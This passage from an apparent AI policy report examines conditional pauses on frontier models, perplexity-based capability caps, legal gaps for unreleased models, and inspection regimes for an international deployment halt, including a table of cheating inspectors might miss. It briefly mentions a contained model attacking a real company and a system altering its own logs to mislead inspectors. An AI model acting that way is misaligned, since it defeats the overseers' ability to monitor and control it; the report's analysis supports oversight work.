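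1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, either directly, from a public notice or through a shared auditor. They then pause work on their own similar models in the same way.
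4. The first developer contains the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme combines a temporary development halt with contained research on the model that failed. The boundary between the two would need careful drafting, because the second step stops fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model), while the fourth step lists it as a possible way to make a model safer.

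Two other definitions would matter even more: what counts as failing a test and when two models are similar. Alaga and Schuett leave both open. They want the threshold for failure to be high, because the intervention is drastic, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. In August 2026, Astra's hacking ability would have been a natural trigger. OpenAI disclosed it to the public and the government, so the information needed for the third step was available. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether Mythos 5 was similar enough to pause, with a commercial interest in deciding that it was not.

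Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to make developers comply:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | The agreement may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | A contract with one auditor that tests everyone's models | Developers can refuse to sign or renew |
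| Legal duty | A regulator's powers | The law may stop at the border |

A shared auditor looks like the best option until legislation exists. It could notify every developer without the companies having to negotiate with each other, which might ease the antitrust problem. It would also judge how similar the companies' systems are, so no company would have to rule on its own product. But the auditor would depend on the companies for access, and probably for income.

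Support for pausing was broad before companies had much to lose by it. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. By August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a way to make the other stop, and Pachocki was telling reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate "across labs and across countries".

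### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a more permanent arrangement in November. Altman and Brockman want the leading developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

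A limit needs a measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main phase of its training and before reinforcement learning. The model gives each possible next token a probability. The calculation is:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

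A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A model's abilities can therefore improve enormously even when its loss falls only slightly.

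Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, so their numbers aren't comparable, and the measure is easy to game. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. If an agreement capped only loss, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

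An independent body could fix the first drawback by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every model on it. The last drawback is harder to fix. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight models with no improvement in perplexity still became more capable about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for closed models under a cap, five years of the cap would allow as much progress as 2.6 years without one. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed companies to concentrate on other methods.

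A cap on perplexity alone would therefore slow development without stopping it. Within a deployment halt, it could still help keep the system from becoming too capable to contain. The cap would apply to models before release, so the facility would need permission both to train a stronger system and to release one. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would make any limit more credible. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays include no such check.

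### The law on unreleased models

A company that keeps its strongest model in-house faces few legal limits in most places. In the European Union, Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption covered such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

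The lawyers' argument is plausible for a hacking test in a sandbox. It is weaker once the model has attacked a real company, and weaker still for a model that hundreds of engineers use every day to write commercial software. If regulators accept the broad reading of the exemption, a developer under a deployment halt could do almost anything with a contained system and call it research. Legislators who wanted a halt would have to narrow the exemption or write separate rules for AGI-level systems.

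California's law regulates developers' internal use of their own models only lightly. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries could alert officials to a problem, but the law gives the office no power to halt the use.

US federal officials have already used export controls to stop a deployment for 18 days. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed those powers for AI systems that people use over the internet. A court might also treat the order as a restriction on speech. Companies would have far more reason to sue if officials used the same powers for a halt of several years. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable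 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a settled review process instead of case-by-case decisions. However, the framework that President Trump set up on June 2 is voluntary.

Antitrust law is another problem because it normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one.

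Public statements in favour of slowing down fall far short of a signed agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic visibly disagreed about pausing in August. The suit could still discourage lawyers from approving the detailed commitments a halt needs. A legal duty to stop would mostly avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

### What states could know about each other

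National laws don't bind foreign laboratories. US security experts warned during the June dispute that government licensing would therefore hold American companies back while China moved ahead. When Anthropic announced the Mythos Preview restriction, it said the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official could reasonably read an American deployment halt as an attempt to build a stronger system in secret.

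Whether a state should keep to a halt depends on how likely it thinks the other side is to do the same. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, releasing a system is worth 6 whatever the other does, and holding back alone is worth nothing. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is better when:

10q > 6

q > 0.6

Good inspection could make the halt stable by raising q, each side's confidence that the other will hold back, above 60%. But if a state that releases alone gains a large advantage, releasing might be worth 12 when the other side holds back and 6 when it doesn't. Releasing is then worth 6 + 6q on average, which is more than the 10q from holding back for any possible q. Even perfect confidence in the other side wouldn't be enough, so the halt would need penalties for breaking it. Inspection could be enough for governments that think a release could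 kill everyone, but a government that sees AGI mainly as a weapon or a source of wealth would probably need penalties too.

Inspection can also detect some kinds of cheating much better than others:

| What inspectors want to establish | What they could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no outside connection | Cables, wireless equipment and the hardware that limits outgoing data | A device that somebody brings in later |
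| Nobody is training a stronger system | Chip numbers, power use and repeats of declared work | Forbidden training described as a safety experiment |
| Staff use the system only for study | Logs, a sample of tasks and private interviews | Commercial work with a plausible research purpose |
| The weights have stayed inside | Storage devices and records of transfers | A copy that somebody made before the inspections began |
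| No outside model has learned from the system | Training records of the developer's new products | Answers that staff reworded before using them |
| The country has no secret facility | Chip sales, electricity use and reports from employees | A site built with stockpiled or smuggled chips |

The physical checks are the most reliable because an inspector can find a network cable without understanding the system. Judging the purpose of the system's work takes an expert, and a system that can alter its logs could mislead even a good one. Inspectors would therefore want logs kept on equipment that neither the system nor the developer controls.

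Random checks help if forbidden work is reasonably common. If a share f of the facility's tasks breaks the rules and inspectors examine n tasks at random, the chance that they examine at least one bad task is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the tasks are forbidden, inspectors who check 300 have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they recognise only half of the forbidden tasks they see, their chance of catching one falls to about 78%. They can make up for that by checking more tasks, but no number of checks will reveal a single forbidden copy of the weights, because the facility only has to copy them once.

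Inspectors also need access that rival states may refuse. To check whether a training run is a safety experiment, they would have to read the training code, which could teach them how to build a better system. The host could instead let them run approved checking software inside the facility and take out only a yes or no answer, but both sides would then have to trust the software and the computers it ran on. Alaga and Schuett suggest simpler methods for companies, including protection for whistleblowers and an auditor with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. These would work much less well in a military laboratory, where an employee who spoke to a foreign inspector could go to prison.

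Secret facilities are even harder to deal with, because inspecting the declared ones reveals nothing about them. To find them, inspectors would have to keep count of the world's AI chips. If there were five million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 50,000 would still be missing, two and a half times as many as the facility in the earlier example used to train its AGI-level system.
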